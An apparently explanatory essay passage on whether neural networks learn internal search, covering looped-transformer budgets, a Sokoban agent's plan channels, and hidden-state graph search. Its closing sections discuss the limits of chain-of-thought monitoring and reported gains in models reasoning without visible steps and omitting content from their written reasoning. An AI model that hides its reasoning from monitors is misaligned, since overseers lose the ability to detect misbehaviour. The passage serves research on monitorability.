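The usable number is smaller still, because the tree starts with too few nodes to use the first loops' full capacity. It has one node at the start, three after one move and nine after two, so the first seven loops can examine only 1,093 nodes altogether. The other 25 loops can examine another 25,000. Together, the loops can cover every position up to eight moves ahead and about 83% of those nine moves ahead.

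The whole tree has 5.2 billion nodes, so examining them all would take at least 5.2 million loops. A bigger model that could handle 100 nodes per position in each loop would search only about four moves deeper. The obstacle is time rather than memory, since a backtracking program can record its place in the tree in about 32 bits.

Searching from both ends greatly reduces the work, if the planner has the final position and can work backwards from it. The planner then needs two trees, each ten moves deep. If each position has three possible predecessors, the trees together have about 177,000 nodes, which is five and a half times the budget of 32,000.

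### Why paths in a listed graph are easier

A path problem in a prompt can seem just as large and still be easy. For example, a graph might have a start node followed by 20 layers of three nodes each, with arrows from every node to all three nodes in the next layer. It also has 3.5 billion routes from the start to the last layer, but only 61 nodes. Repeated squaring doesn't list the routes, and five loops are enough to cover all 20 steps.

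This works because the routes merge. Every route to a layer ends at one of three nodes, and each node already has a place in the prompt. In the tree, every sequence of moves leads to a different position, which the model has to generate itself.

Many planning problems lie between these two cases, because different sequences of moves sometimes lead to the same position. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The number of arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no prompt could list them all for a large board. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. High accuracy on graph connectivity is therefore weak evidence that a model could solve large planning problems.

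### What learned heuristics change

A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that tells the planner which choices look promising. If a heuristic leaves an average of 1.6 choices per move instead of three, the 20-move tree shrinks to about 32,000 nodes, which roughly matches the budget. The planner can also keep only the 333 best partial plans and examine their 999 continuations in each loop. This search takes 20 loops but fails if the correct plan ever ranks below 333rd.

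A perfect heuristic would leave one choice per move, so the planner would examine 20 nodes and do no searching. A network can therefore replace search with heuristics to almost any degree, and success on a planning task doesn't show how much it searched. The best programs for Go, chess and shogi in 2019 used both search and heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues note that people wrote the tree search by hand, while the programs learned the heuristics in training.

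Heuristics also don't remove the need for an open-ended search. They reduce the work on problems where they are accurate. When they are wrong, the planner has to detect this and keep searching, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence of learned search comes from networks that play Sokoban, which are recurrent convolutional networks, not transformers. In Sokoban, boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Each network has three layers and runs them three times with the same weights before each move, which gives nine layers of computation. It also keeps its state from one move to the next. Training rewards it for solving levels but gives it no model of the game and no planning procedure.

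Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count such an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. In one example, the agent first planned an appealing route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was impossible. Changing the plan inside the network also changed the agent's actions.

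Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network stores its plan in *path channels*, grids of numbers in which a high value means "push in this direction from this square". It builds the plan as follows:

1. It marks likely moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue in a straight line.
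3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights that extend a path carry these values back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another path grow.
4. When two paths compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 88.1% of cases. They also found the main features in four other trained networks.

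This agent has candidates, memory and selection, and its backtracking removes bad paths. It is less clear whether it has a score. The strength of a path works somewhat like an estimate of its value, but it doesn't match the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because a path's strength doesn't depend on its length. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because it connects a box to a target sooner.

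Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They don't regard the transformers in earlier work, which fit a regression line to examples in a prompt, as agentic. Their claim is reasonable if a local preference between paths counts as an objective, but harder to defend if the network must represent the value of a whole plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of agent, looked for such a value with a probe and didn't find one. It also found no correlation between the agent's thinking time and the number of nodes expanded by A*, a standard search algorithm.

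The agent can give itself more time by walking in circles before it pushes a box. According to the 2024 study, its plans change 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. This simple way of matching computation to difficulty seems to have limited benefits. Showing the agent the first view of a level ten times, so that it could think before moving, raised its solve rate by 4.7%. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards. It already had the search procedure it needed for a 40 × 40 level, but it couldn't sustain a plan of that length until Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

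### Forward search in a chain of hidden states

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) found a learned search in a small transformer. The prompt lists the arrows of a graph and names a root node and two candidates. The model must pick the candidate that the root leads to. Training problems took 3 to 6 hops, and test problems took 7 to 12.

The model takes six thinking steps before it answers. In each step, it feeds its last output vector back in as the input at a new position. The model therefore adds one item at a time, as in written reasoning, but each item is a vector rather than a word. A looped transformer instead revises all positions in place. Cheng and Zhang state that they didn't include looped transformers in their comparison.

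In the strictest version, the model had to answer from the six vectors alone, without further access to the graph. This version was the most accurate on the longer problems, and a model trained on written proofs was the least accurate. The model trained on proofs tended to choose its first step by the number of arrows at each neighbouring node, a shortcut that had worked on the training problems.

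To test whether the vectors carried out a search, Cheng and Zhang changed two arrows at a chosen distance from the root so that the correct answer switched. They then copied a single thinking vector from the run on the changed graph into the run on the original one. When the change was close to the root, copying an early vector could switch the answer. When the change was further away, only later vectors had this effect. We would expect this if the vectors record how far the search has got.

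Cheng and Zhang also identified the parts involved. One attention head looks up the arrows leaving the nodes reached so far, and a feed-forward layer helps add the new nodes to the next vector. Eight of the model's 20 components alone reproduced 90.9% of its choices on new problems. The other 12 reproduced 52.7%, which is close to chance.

This is good evidence that training can discover a forward search without being shown the steps. But the task is the easy kind, where the graph is already listed, and it has only 38 arrows in the longer tests. The model follows all branches at once, so it never has to choose one or backtrack. It always takes six steps, even on harder problems, and covers up to 12 hops by advancing more than one hop in some steps.

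### When training rewards only the final answer

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how many planning steps ordinary transformers can learn to do without writing them down. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a source node. The model must name the first node on the branch that ends at the target. No local clue identifies that node, so the model has to trace the branch internally. They trained each model on a single branch length, so it couldn't learn short plans first and build on them.

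| Model and test | Longest plan, in steps |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Fine-tuned models on longer branches than in training | 8 |
| Models trained to write out their steps | 20, the most that Xu and colleagues tried |

The limits for hidden planning are generous, because they count any result that is clearly better than guessing.

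The main difficulty is discovering the method. Models first learn to name any neighbour of the source, which is right 20% of the time with five branches. Tracing only part of a branch is no more accurate than this guess, so training does not reward a partly correct method, and Hubinger and colleagues' concern about gradual improvement applies. Models trained directly on plans of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, yet some that had learned shorter plans could solve plans of those lengths in tests.

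Looping would supply the repetition that this task needs, because each further step is the same computation, but it wouldn't supply the missing feedback. The looped models that learned to follow many hops all trained on a mixture of short and long problems. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work in which even small ordinary transformers learned from such a mixture to plan at least 15 steps ahead. Real training data also mixes easy and hard problems, so their ceiling may overstate how difficult hidden planning is to learn in practice.

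### Open-ended search already happens in text

A model without loops in depth can still search for a long time by writing down a candidate, testing it, noting that it failed and trying another, with the text as its memory. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can do a complete depth-first search this way, writing each node as it visits it. They also prove that it can learn to do this from suitable training examples.

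Extra layers let the model look further ahead before it writes the next node. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check what lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or 33 steps with eight layers. The model uses its layers for the part of the search that can run in parallel, and works through the long sequence of choices and retreats in the text it writes.

AI agents take this further. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes systems that browse the internet, write and run code, and work on open-ended tasks without supervision. Such an agent can spend hours trying a plan, seeing how it fails and revising it. Each pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, but the agent can keep searching for as long as its time and storage allow. The question about looped transformers is therefore mainly where a search takes place and who can see it.

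*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the method is imperfect and may be fragile. The method can't detect a search that stays in a looped model's activations.

### Hard problems without visible reasoning

AI models are already getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. In one test, the institute gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

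The institute also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

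Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains a common measure of this ability, the time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model gets right 50% of the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

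We can't convert these minutes into a number of loops or search steps. A model might solve a 40-minute problem by recognizing the right method at once, just as a strong heuristic can replace a large search tree. But Astra also did much better on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of lookups, so better recognition is probably not the whole explanation. This weakens Xu and colleagues' conclusion that models may have to write out complex reasoning, which they based on tests of models no newer than GPT-5.4.

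The tests measure only answers, so they can't show whether Astra searched or whether its architecture contains a loop. To find an open-ended search, researchers would need to look inside a model and check whether it examines more candidates, over more steps, when the first ones fail.
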